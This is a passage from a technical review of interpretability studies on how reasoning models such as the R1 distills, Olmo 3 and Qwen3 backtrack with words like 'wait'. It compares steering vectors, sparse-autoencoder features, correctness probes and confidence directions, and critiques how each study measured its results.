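When Ward and colleagues added the base model's vector to the distill's activations, "wait" and "hmm" became much more common. Adding the distill's own vector had about as large an effect. Neither vector had this effect on the base model. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, while two random directions in the models' 4,096-dimensional activation space would have a similarity close to zero. Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning repurposed a representation the base model already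 had.

The similarity is weak evidence for this. The distill started out as the base model and both processed the same text, so many of their directions are probably similar. Comparing the two models' directions for an unrelated behaviour would show whether 0.74 is unusual. The steering result is more convincing, because a vector computed entirely from the base model's activations changed the distill's behaviour. But the traces and the points of backtracking came from the distill, so the base model only had to represent something that tends to precede backtracking, such as a doubtful claim or the end of a step. Ward and colleagues suspect that the direction represents a more abstract concept, which the two models use differently. The base model could also have responded to the vector in a way that a count of "wait" and "hmm" would miss.

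They compared the backtracking vector with five other interventions: adding the average activation, adding random noise, enlarging the existing activation, and steering with vectors for deduction and for initialising. The backtracking vector had by far the clearest effect, but noise also made "wait" noticeably more common, and the noisy outputs they looked at still made sense. A distill may therefore tend to recheck its work when something disturbs its activations, which would fit Goodfire's hypothesis that R1 detects and corrects its own confusion. The noise result also means that comparing a steered model only with an unsteered one can overstate how much of the effect is specific to the vector.

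Ward and colleagues next checked whether the vector simply makes the word "wait" more likely. They used the logit lens, which converts a vector from an earlier layer directly into token scores. The base model's layer-10 vector did not directly favour "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, but they steered the model less effectively. The layer-10 vector must therefore work through what the later layers compute from it.

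Ward and colleagues also tried using the direction as a detector, by measuring how strongly it was present in ordinary, unsteered traces. It was present almost throughout, and in a problem about an ant walking along the edges of a cube, it was active on tokens across the trace, not only near "wait". The distill sometimes backtracked without it and often did not backtrack when it was present. The direction's presence is therefore a poor predictor of backtracking, even though adding it can cause backtracking. Adding it at low strengths also had little effect. They suspect that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

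### What counting "wait" measures

In the same paper, Ward and colleagues tested their count of the word "wait" against GPT-4o's labels. Precision is the share of sentences containing "wait" that GPT-4o labeled as backtracking, and recall is the share of sentences labeled as backtracking that contained "wait".

| Steering strength | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.4% | 64.9% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
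| 8 | 48.1% | 68.0% |
| 12 | 47.7% | 62.9% |

Under strong steering, GPT-4o classified fewer than half of the "wait" sentences as backtracking, so the word count is least reliable where it shows the largest effects. The error can be estimated, since the number of backtracking sentences equals the number of "wait" sentences times precision divided by recall. If strong steering made "wait" sentences five times as common, GPT-4o's count of backtracking sentences would still rise to about 3.9 times its original level.

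GPT-4o's labels are also imperfect. When Ward and colleagues read the sentences, they judged about 83% of those with "wait" to be real backtracking. Some of the disagreement arose because GPT-4o had labelled backtracking sentences as uncertainty. Similar mislabelling could explain part of the overlap between the two vectors in the study by Venhoff and colleagues.

Counting "wait" is a reasonable way to compare steering vectors, but even a perfect count wouldn't measure how well a model corrects itself. A model can write that it will check something and then find nothing, as in the page-number problem from *Thought Anchors*.

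### Features that raise or lower "wait"

Researchers must label backtracking before they can compute its direction. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, needed only the positions of the word "wait". They trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features on layer 15 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of two models with one shared list of features.

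They wanted to know how much each feature contributes to the probability that the next token is a form of "wait". Switching off each feature in turn would take more than 32,000 runs per text, so they adapted attribution patching:

contribution of feature j ≈ fⱼ · (vⱼ · ∂M/∂a),

where fⱼ is the feature's strength, vⱼ its direction in the distill and M the total probability of the "wait" tokens. They averaged this over 620 traces, each cut off just before the first "wait", and kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

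The features that raised the probability of "wait" were mostly active on "wait" and "But". Strengthening them often produced only "wait wait wait", so many of them may just promote the word. The features that lowered the probability were more varied, with some active where the model restarts its argument and others where it finishes. More of them were specific to the distilled model, although Troitskii and colleagues warn that this classification is imperfect.

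Troitskii and colleagues steered with all 100 features at ten strengths, but only on one problem, which asks for three primes that add up to 100. One feature made the model return to its initial approach, another made it repeat that it didn't know, and a third led to remarks about the news. Strengthening the features that make "wait" less likely delayed the word's next appearance, as expected. Strengthening those that make it more likely should have brought the word forward but instead delayed it slightly, which they attribute to steering too strongly.

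Troitskii and colleagues also ran a larger test of four features on 100 problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. They steered only the first 100 tokens of each response, because steering the whole response made it worse. Without steering, the distilled model solved 81% of these problems.

| Feature | Effect on "wait" | Accuracy | Change in median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 188 | Lowers | 84% | +28% |
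| 744 | Lowers | 81% | +39% |
| 25929 | Lowers | 79% | +21% |
| 31748 | Raises | 61% | +45% |

With 100 problems, the first three accuracy figures are too close to 81% to show any effect, but the drop to 61% is too large to be chance. All four features made responses longer, including the three that make "wait" less likely, so traces can get longer without more "wait" moments. The feature that makes "wait" more likely added the most text and lowered accuracy the most, which is a good reason not to treat the word as a sign of better reasoning.

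### Sparse-autoencoder features for reasoning words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, also started from words, but used ten of them. They compared R1's traces with ordinary written solutions to the same problems and picked words that were far more common in the traces and fit the idea of reasoning, such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". They trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on layer 19 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using chat data and R1 traces. Each feature then got a ReasonScore:

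ReasonScore = (share of activity near reasoning words) · H^0.7 − (share of activity elsewhere).

"Near" means from two tokens before a reasoning word to three after it. Each share is the feature's average activity divided by the total for all features. H measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 if it responds to only one to 1 if it responds to all ten equally, so a feature that detects only "wait" scores low. Galichin and colleagues examined the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

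They steered with each of the 46 on MATH-500. Nine improved accuracy by at least half a point, 29 changed it little, and eight reduced it by up to four points. They then tested the best nine, plus one that shortened responses, on three benchmarks. The table shows accuracy by majority vote over four responses and, in brackets, the average trace length in thousands of tokens.

| Feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
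|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 4395 (reflection) | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

Galichin and colleagues report that amplifying reasoning features lengthens traces by 20.5% and improves results by 2.2 points on MATH-500, but these figures come from different features. Feature 16778 lengthened traces by 20.5% and gained 0.8 points, while feature 4395 gained 2.2 points with traces about 5% longer. The largest gain on AIME 2024 came from feature 61104, which shortened traces on all three benchmarks. That benchmark has only 30 problems, so the 13.4-point gain is four more correct answers. The MATH-500 gains are probably somewhat too high, since Galichin and colleagues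 chose nine of the features because they did well on MATH-500.

They also tested whether the features exist before reasoning training. They trained a new autoencoder on the base model with ordinary text, then continued training it with the distill's activations, with reasoning traces, or with both. They counted a feature as present if the new autoencoder had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. None of the 46 features was present at the start. After continued training on the base model with reasoning traces, 4% were present. After training with both the distill and the traces, 51% or 60% were present, depending on the order of the steps.

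This seems to conflict with Ward and colleagues' finding that the base model already has a backtracking direction. However, the studies looked at different layers, and whether a feature counts as present in the base model depends on the similarity threshold. The two directions that Ward and colleagues call a shared representation have a similarity of 0.74, which would barely have passed the threshold. A base-model feature that fine-tuning rotated a little further would count as absent, a limitation that Galichin and colleagues acknowledge. The studies agree that the distill uses such directions in a way the base model does not.

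It is also uncertain how well the autoencoder represents the distilled model. In the 2025 version of their paper, Galichin and colleagues report that it accounts for 68.5% of the variance in the activations. They report 84.2% in the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026, although the feature numbers and steering results are the same.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, doubt that such features represent reasoning. Part of their argument is that the sparsity penalty can make an autoencoder keep a word and lose the reasoning process that comes with it. In a simplified model where the features are at right angles to each other, the penalty λ reduces every feature's strength by λ/2 and sets any strength below that to zero. Suppose λ/2 is 0.5. A fixed cue such as "wait", with a strength of 2 in a single feature,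 is reduced to 1.5. A reasoning process of the same total size, spread over 100 features at 0.2 each, is reduced to zero.

They then tested features from six models, including features from the layer-19 autoencoder that Galichin and colleagues had trained. For each model and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text, then inserted a few of the words most strongly associated with each feature into the web text. In the distilled model, this at least weakly activated 77 of the 100 features chosen using one reasoning dataset and 59 of the 100 chosen using the other.

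For features that didn't respond, Gemini 3 Pro wrote ordinary text meant to activate them and paraphrased reasoning text so that it would not. None of the 248 such features across the models, including 40 from the distill, passed as a real reasoning feature. Many activated on phrases such as "I need to figure out".

Ma and colleagues selected features by a different method and may have tested few of the 46, so their results don't directly refute Galichin and colleagues. Their definition is also intentionally strict, since it requires a feature to respond to reasoning however it is worded. They accept that a model could represent reasoning across many features. Their results do show that a feature's activity around reasoning words is not enough to identify what the feature represents.

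### Probes that predict whether an intermediate answer is right

To backtrack at the right moments, a model would need some signal of whether its current answer is correct. Zhang, Chen and colleagues searched for this signal in five distills (all but Qwen-14B) and in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning (*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, 2025).

Zhang and colleagues split each trace where words such as "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a new line of reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the intermediate answer from each part and compared it with the correct one. They then trained a small classifier to predict whether each intermediate answer was correct, using the last layer's activation at the end of that part. The classifier could have a hidden layer, but a linear one often did well enough.

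They report AUROC scores above 0.7 throughout, and above 0.9 for the Qwen-32B distill on AIME problems. They also describe the probes as well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers a probe rates as 80% likely to be right are right. Their detailed results are slightly less favourable. The AUROC for the Llama-8B distill on logic puzzles was 0.67, and the average calibration error, which they report as below 0.1, reached 0.14 for one distill on AIME.

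The Llama-8B probes transferred well between two sets of mathematics problems but less well to other material. A probe trained on MATH scored 0.83 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.63 on the logic puzzles. It scored 0.76 on AIME, but its calibration error rose to 0.28, so its confidence no longer matched how often the answers were right.

The probe detected some of the signal before the model had written the answer. On MATH, its accuracy peaked at 79% at the end of a part and was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through. These figures are hard to interpret because about 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so always predicting "right" would do almost as well as the best probe. The AUROC of 0.84 on MATH is better evidence, because that rule would score only 0.5.

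A probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, did much worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long traces strengthens the signal. But the chat model also wrote different, shorter solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

Zhang and colleagues also used the probe to stop R1-Distill-Llama-8B early on MATH. Stopping at the first answer that the probe scored at 85% or higher used about 24% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell from 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 90% used 19% fewer tokens and kept accuracy at 88.6%. With a similar number of tokens, stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe.

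They conclude that the distill has information about correctness that it doesn't use efficiently. But the probe may partly have learned which problems are easy, as Bulut found with another early-prediction test. A probe that detected only easy problems could still save tokens by stopping the model early on those and letting it continue on the others. Scoring the probe on right and wrong answers to the same problem would distinguish the two explanations.

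### What steering can show about mechanism

Zhang and colleagues found a signal that predicts correctness, but they didn't test whether changing it alters the model's behaviour. The direction that Ward and colleagues found does change behaviour, though it predicts it poorly. An explanation of backtracking would have to connect these findings by showing what makes the model uncertain about a step and how that uncertainty leads it to write "Wait".

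Steering shows only that a change in activations is enough to produce a behaviour, not that the model normally produces it that way. The change is often large. Venhoff and colleagues scaled their vectors to the length of an average activation, and Troitskii and colleagues steered at up to one and a half times the length of the activation itself. Adding a vector to an activation of the same length turns the activation by 45 degrees if the two are at right angles. The model may never reach such a state on its own, so steering could make it backtrack through a different process from the one it normally uses.

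Subtracting a vector is closer to a test of whether the model needs the direction, but it has a similar weakness, because subtracting a fixed amount can push the activation well past zero. A cleaner experiment would remove only the amount of the direction present at each token and check whether ordinary backtracking stops. Some backtracking would probably remain, since Ward and colleagues saw the distilled model backtrack without their direction.

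In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used R1's training recipe to train a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They found that switching off as few as three attention heads could stop the model from checking its own answers. This shows that the heads are necessary for checking in that model, which adding a vector can't show. They also report similar components in their base model and in a general R1 model. However, the Countdown model always wrote its reasoning in the same rigid format, which made the checking much easier to locate than in an ordinary trace.

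*From Reasoning to Answer* (2025), a study of the distilled models that comes closer to ordinary use, identifies attention heads that track the reasoning trace, including its moments of self-reflection, while the model writes its answer. It also finds that small changes to the trace's activations can flip the answer. The answer therefore depends on what the model computed during the trace, but this doesn't explain why the model backtracked. Troitskii and colleagues likewise leave open how features in one layer affect those in later layers, the part of the mechanism that a single steering vector leaves out.

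## Whether findings on the distilled models hold for other reasoning models

The distills learned to reason only by imitation, so results about them may not apply to models that also went through reinforcement learning. Several studies from 2026 compare distills with models trained differently or examine the same questions in other models. They find that steering changes backtracking similarly in every model tested. Other results vary with training: what a base model contributes, where the word "wait" comes from, and whether confidence predicts when a model will stop.

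### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used nine pairs of base and reasoning models to test how much of a reasoning model's ability its base model already has. Four of the reasoning models are R1 distills, and four are Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models, trained with reinforcement learning directly from Qwen2.5 base models, with no traces to imitate. The ninth, QwQ-32B, was fine-tuned on traces and then trained with reinforcement learning.

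For each pair they built a hybrid, in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model determines when to steer it:

1. They ran the reasoning model on 12,102 exam questions and averaged its activations over each sentence. They then trained a very small sparse autoencoder on these averages, with only 5 to 15 features in the versions they selected. Each feature serves as a category of reasoning step, such as "numeric computation" or "problem restatement".
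2. They fed the reasoning model's traces to the base model and marked every token where the base model would have written something else. The autoencoder assigned a category to each of these points.
3. For each category they trained one steering vector for the base model, along with a small network that sets its strength. The training made the reasoning model's token more likely at the points of disagreement.
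4. On a new problem, both models predict each token. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token. If they disagree, the autoencoder picks the strongest category from the reasoning model's activations, and the hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model, which then produces the token.

The result is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base).

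On MATH-500, for example, the Qwen2.5-32B base model solved 61.1% of the problems, ORZ-32B solved 95.8% and their hybrid solved 81.8%. The hybrid therefore recovered 20.7 of the 34.7 percentage points between the two models, or about 60%. A negative recovery means that the hybrid did worse than the base model.

| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | 1,000 other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
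| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Imitation | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Imitation | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Imitation | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% |
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
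| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

The ORZ hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for the distills, which matches the average over GSM8K and MATH-500, but the average is about 8.5% when the third set of problems is included. It is this low largely because of the two smaller distills, as the hybrids for the 14B and 32B distills recovered roughly 15–20%.

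They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps its base model can already carry out, while imitation teaches it new ones. The three 32B models provide the cleanest evidence because they share a base model. At 1.5B, the distilled model started from a mathematics model and ORZ from a general one.

Venhoff and colleagues tested whether each part of the hybrid matters by randomizing parts of it in the ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B pairs, but they didn't run these tests on the distills. The full hybrids recovered about 77% on GSM8K and MATH-500. Choosing the category at random lowered this to 20–28%, and using random vectors made the hybrids worse than the base models.

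They also argue that the hybrid can't simply pass on the reasoning model's answers, because it has few vectors and steers only 5–12% of tokens in the ORZ pairs. Those limits don't rule it out, because a choice among 15 categories can carry almost 4 bits, so 100 steered tokens could carry far more information than a three-digit answer needs. The random-category test doesn't rule it out either, though nothing suggests that the hybrids work this way.

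Some of the gap may also be due to prompting, since the reasoning models were told to reason step by step, but the base models and hybrids got only a plain question. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, a study of the word "wait", Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that the Qwen2.5-32B base model scored 10.8% on MATH-500 with one prompt template and 35.8% with another. However, prompting can't easily explain why the 32B distill and ORZ-32B differ, because their base model got the same prompt.

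The distills' own scores also look high for responses of at most 2,048 tokens. Venhoff and colleagues report 97.5% on MATH-500 for the 32B distill, while Kou and colleagues measured 89.5% on 200 of the problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Using the lower figure would raise the distill's recovery from about 15% to 19%, still far below ORZ-32B's.

A more serious possibility is that the method suits ORZ's style of writing better. In the hybrid for the 14B distill, 82% of the steering on MATH-500 was for restating the problem and 17% was for remarks about the model's own thinking. For ORZ-32B, calculation was the most common category. Much of the difference between the distill and its base model may therefore be in R1's phrasing, and steering the base model towards that phrasing wouldn't necessarily help it solve problems. Venhoff and colleagues accept that recovery could be low because they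 failed to find good vectors, rather than because the distill has new mechanisms.

QwQ-32B's recovery was about 20%, almost the same as the 32B distill's and far below ORZ-32B's. R1 also went through fine-tuning on traces before its main reinforcement learning, so on this measure it might resemble the distills more than ORZ, but nobody has built a hybrid for R1 to test this.

### How this fits with a backtracking direction in the base model

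Ward and colleagues had concluded that R1-Distill-Llama-8B repurposes a backtracking direction its base model already had. This seems to conflict with the hybrid result for the same two models. The hybrid was no better than the base model overall, which suggests that the base model had almost nothing to build on.

Both can be true if the distill learned a new response to an old signal. The base model's vector made the distill, but not the base model, write "wait" more often. So the base model had the signal, but its later layers didn't turn it into backtracking. The hybrid relies on those layers, so it would fail wherever they lack the right response. Ward and colleagues would call the distill's new response repurposing, while Venhoff and colleagues would call it a new mechanism.

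The results conflict if "repurposing" means that the distill learned only when to backtrack. Ward and colleagues' evidence doesn't support that claim, because it concerns a single direction and the frequency of two words. The hybrid experiment measures whether the model solves problems, which depends on much more than backtracking.

Repeating Ward and colleagues' test on an ORZ model would help. If the base model already has the mechanism, it should respond to its own vector. But their method of counting words like "wait" wouldn't work for ORZ-32B, since Kou and colleagues found only four uses of "wait" in about 2.4 million tokens of its output.

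### Where "wait" comes from

Kou and colleagues counted "wait" in the output of 120 released or final models, mostly on MATH-500, and compared the counts with how each model was trained. They looked at 18 cases of reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model that hardly used the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 cases "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens.

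The exception was a model trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, which reached 0.29. Qwen3's pretraining included extra reasoning and synthetic data, so Kou and colleagues suggest that the word was already latent in the base model.

After fine-tuning on reasoning traces, by contrast, 13 of 14 models whose base almost never used "wait" came to use it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's rate rose from under 0.01 to 3.25. The exception was NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B. Although it was trained on responses from R1-0528, an updated R1, it tends to open sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. Counting "wait" would therefore miss much of any backtracking in that model.

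OLMo 3 can show when in training a model starts using the word, because its developer, Ai2, released checkpoints from successive stages. DeepSeek didn't do this for R1. After pretraining, Ai2 trained the model on a more selective mix of data that included reasoning traces, a stage called mid-training. A third stage completed the base model. Ai2 then trained an RL-Zero version by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, and a Think version by fine-tuning, preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse responses) and reinforcement learning.

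| OLMo 3 7B checkpoint | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| After mid-training | 4.03 | 35.7% |
| Finished base model | 4.94 | 51.2% |
| RL-Zero, final | 12.68 | 84.9% |
| Think, before reinforcement learning | 3.86 | 90.0% |
| Think, final | 4.52 | 91.0% |

(The sampling settings for Think differ from those for the other rows, so its rates are comparable only with each other.)

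The jump in uses of "wait" at mid-training strongly suggests that the word came from the data, although Kou and colleagues didn't trace it to particular examples. Human annotators judged 15 of 27 uses sampled from the mid-training checkpoint to be reflective, meaning that the model was reconsidering.

Reinforcement learning more than doubled the rate in RL-Zero but changed it little in Think. The increase in RL-Zero depends on training details. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value, while Ai2's version had reached 1.58 times at the same step.

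They also trained a model to use the word, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions with sentences opening in "Wait,". The model then used it 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word did not appear in about 3 million tokens of output, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. The original token limit favoured short responses, but a repeat with a much higher limit gave nearly the same result. The word is therefore not necessary for large gains in accuracy.

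Two other models in the study are R1 distills that developers trained further with reinforcement learning, a step DeepSeek left out. Among finished responses, the rate of "wait" rose from 3.65 in the 1.5B distill to 4.07 in DeepScaleR, which was built from it, and from 2.79 in the 14B distill to 3.21 in Light-R1-14B-DS. Reinforcement learning made little difference in these models, so the distills probably give a reasonable picture of how often the word appears in models that developers train further in this way.

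All the reinforcement learning runs in the study used models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show what happened in R1-Zero, where DeepSeek saw "wait" become common only late in training. DeepSeek-V3-Base may have used the word occasionally before reinforcement learning, or reinforcement learning may work differently in larger models.

### Testing whether "wait" follows an error

A model's frequent use of "wait" could be a response to errors or just a habit. To test this, Kou and colleagues took the opening steps of correct solutions and made a copy of each opening with one arithmetic error added. The model continued both versions, and the researchers recorded whether it used a word such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually" within the next two sentences.

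The hit rate H is how often this happened after an error, and the false-alarm rate F is how often it happened without one. From these they calculated two standard measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means that the alarm separates errors from correct steps better. A lower c means that it goes off more readily in general.

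For "wait" alone, the OLMo 3 base model had a hit rate of 47.1% and a false-alarm rate of 19.9% (d′ = 0.77, c = 0.46). After RL-Zero training, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4% (d′ = 1.29, c = 0.01). The word had become a better signal of errors, but also more common after correct steps. Kou and colleagues had instead predicted that its link to errors would weaken.

Even the RL-Zero model's "waits" are often false alarms when errors are rare. At these rates, if one step in twenty were wrong, about 13% of its "waits" would follow an error, compared with 11% of the base model's.

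In the Think versions of OLMo 3, reinforcement learning had a much smaller effect on how well words like "wait" track errors. For all such words, d′ rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7B model and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32B model. Researchers therefore have to measure what "wait" indicates separately for each model. These results are for OLMo 3, so they don't show how well the word tracks errors in an R1 distill.

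Using a language model to label backtracking doesn't fully solve the problem. On a sample of 60 sentences, human annotators found that revisions rose from an estimated 1.3% to 15.9% of sentences during RL-Zero training. A small Qwen model used as a judge found a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while a second judge, gpt-oss-20b, found a rise, as the humans did. The GPT-4o labels in the steering studies may be more accurate, but their errors could also differ between models.

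### Confidence and commitment in three 32B models

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) ran the same experiments on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Olmo 3 32B Think and Qwen3-32B in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They looked at "answer proposals", sentences where the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop.

All three models kept reasoning long after finding their answer, and most rechecking led back to the same answer. In 84–89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer several times, on average 4.7 times in the distill, 6.0 in Qwen3 and 8.6 in Olmo 3.

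To look for a cause inside the models, Cheng and colleagues added a sentence after each answer proposal asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They calculated the average rating from the probabilities of the ten digits, then computed a confidence direction as the difference of means between high-confidence and low-confidence cases. For comparison, they computed a commitment direction from the difference between a trace's last proposal and its earlier ones.

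They then added or subtracted each direction at a single token. The table shows how much this changed the probability that the next word signals backtracking, such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm", and the stated confidence on the ten-point scale.

| Model | Direction | Backtracking, subtracted | Backtracking, added | Confidence, subtracted | Confidence, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | +0.361 | −0.224 | −3.50 | +1.22 |
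| Olmo 3 32B | Commitment | +0.258 | −0.298 | −0.47 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3-32B | Confidence | +0.423 | −0.222 | −3.28 | +1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | Commitment | +0.399 | −0.242 | −0.63 | +0.60 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Confidence | +0.403 | −0.341 | −5.20 | +0.89 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Commitment | +0.432 | −0.382 | −0.29 | +0.27 |

The confidence direction changed backtracking about as much as the commitment direction did in all three models, but the commitment direction had little effect on stated confidence. The increases in confidence are small partly because many ratings were already near 9, so the decreases give a better comparison. The two directions are almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028 around the layers where steering works best, so the confidence direction is unlikely to be just another version of the commitment direction.

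Cheng and colleagues measured the confidence direction without steering and found that in Olmo 3 and Qwen3 it was stronger at answers the model went on to accept, with rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.64. The correlation was zero in the distill. In all three models, though, the direction's strength correlated with the probability of a backtracking word.

Ward and colleagues similarly found that their backtracking direction in R1-Distill-Llama-8B could trigger backtracking but predicted it poorly. The results for Olmo 3 and Qwen3 suggest that this weak link may be specific to the distilled models. Cheng and colleagues note that both Olmo 3 and Qwen3 went through reinforcement learning, which may strengthen the connection between confidence and stopping. This explanation is a hypothesis, because the comparison covers only three models, which also differ in their data and developers. Olmo 3's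 released training stages would allow a direct test.

Steering also changed the length of whole traces. The table first shows how steering from an answer proposal in the middle of a trace to the end changed the number of further answer proposals. The other columns show the effect of weak steering towards confidence from the first token, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Model | Further proposals, more confident | Further proposals, less confident | Response length | Accuracy (percentage points) |
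|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −6.21 | +6.01 | −15.2% | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | −1.98 | +4.93 | −8.4% | −0.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −4.36 | +3.31 | −20.0% | −1.2 |

In the mid-trace experiment, steering towards confidence shortened the rest of the response by an average of 1,323 tokens across the three models, and steering away from it added 2,511. Accuracy changed little at the chosen steering strengths.

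Steering from the first token reduced accuracy more on hard problems. Olmo 3's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, perhaps because the model became too confident while it was still choosing an approach. Waiting until token 5,000 to steer recovered most of the lost accuracy but halved the savings. The distill's AIME accuracy, however, fell from 63.3% without steering to 60.8% with immediate steering and 58.3% with delayed steering. With only four attempts at each problem, these differences may be due to chance.

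These results show that a direction derived from stated confidence can control backtracking in models with quite different training. Cheng and colleagues also saw traces that ended with the model accepting an answer only because it had already spent a long time on the problem, so high confidence can't be the only reason for stopping.

### Bursts of backtracking in Qwen3-8B

The timing of backtracking may be a better sign of whether a model is struggling than the total amount. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) examined 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and 2025. They split each trace into lines and had the same model, with its thinking mode off, score how strongly each line backtracked. They then grouped the backtracks into bursts, placing two in the same burst if they started no more than 500 words apart.

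Wrong traces on AIME 2024 contained an average of 3.99 bursts of two or more backtracks, compared with 1.21 in correct traces, counting only lines that scored at least 50 out of 100. On AIME 2025, the averages were 3.36 and 1.42. The first such backtrack usually came earlier in correct traces, after about 2,500 words on AIME 2024 compared with 3,500 in wrong ones, so an early backtrack is not a sign of a wrong answer.

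Much of the difference in the number of bursts comes from length. On AIME 2024, the median wrong trace had 14,898 words and the median correct one 5,752. Dividing the average number of bursts by these lengths gives roughly 2.7 per 10,000 words for wrong traces and 2.1 for correct ones. The traces differ more in the timing of backtracks, which at this threshold made up about 10% of lines in the last twentieth of wrong traces and under 2% in correct ones. As with Zhang and colleagues' probe, comparing attempts at the same problem would show how much of this is due to problem difficulty.

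Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found more bursts in wrong traces in ten further combinations of model and dataset, including some with Phi-4-reasoning and Qwen3.5-9B. Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning by fine-tuning on reasoning traces, as DeepSeek did with the distills, so the pattern doesn't seem to require reinforcement learning. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi didn't test an R1 distill. The models also scored their own traces on different scales, so the sizes of the effects aren't comparable across models.

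They also used bursts to decide when to abandon a trace. On AIME 2024, 73.2% of all traces were correct. A rule applied after 5,000 words discarded 64.6% of the traces, but only 68.2% of those it kept were correct, a lower share than if it had kept them all. Applied after 12,000 words, the rule raised accuracy to 79.4%, but discarding every trace longer than 12,000 words raised it to 80.6%. Bursts help describe how wrong traces differ from correct ones, but they are a poor way to predict early on which traces will be wrong. Zhang and colleagues' probe did better as a stopping rule on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, although they tested it on easier problems.

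### Which distill findings have been repeated

| Finding | Distills used | Other models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a direction changes how often a model backtracks | Llama-8B, Qwen-1.5B, Qwen-14B | Olmo 3 32B, Qwen3-32B | Repeated, with differently constructed directions |
| Activations predict whether an intermediate answer is right | All except Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B, in the same study | Repeated |
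| A direction can steer backtracking but predict it poorly | Llama-8B | Olmo 3 32B, Qwen3-32B | Qualified: their confidence direction also tracks stopping |
| "Wait" is a usable marker of backtracking | Several | 120 models | Qualified: many models trained only by reinforcement learning hardly use it |
| Plans affect the answer more than calculations do | Qwen-14B, Llama-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qualified: a different measure gave a different ranking |
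| The base model already has the backtracking direction | Llama-8B | None known | No rerun found |
| Accuracy depends more on receiver heads than on other heads | Qwen-14B | None known | No rerun found |
| An unmentioned hint gradually biases the reasoning | Qwen-14B | Two smaller models, given the distill's own traces | No independent rerun found |

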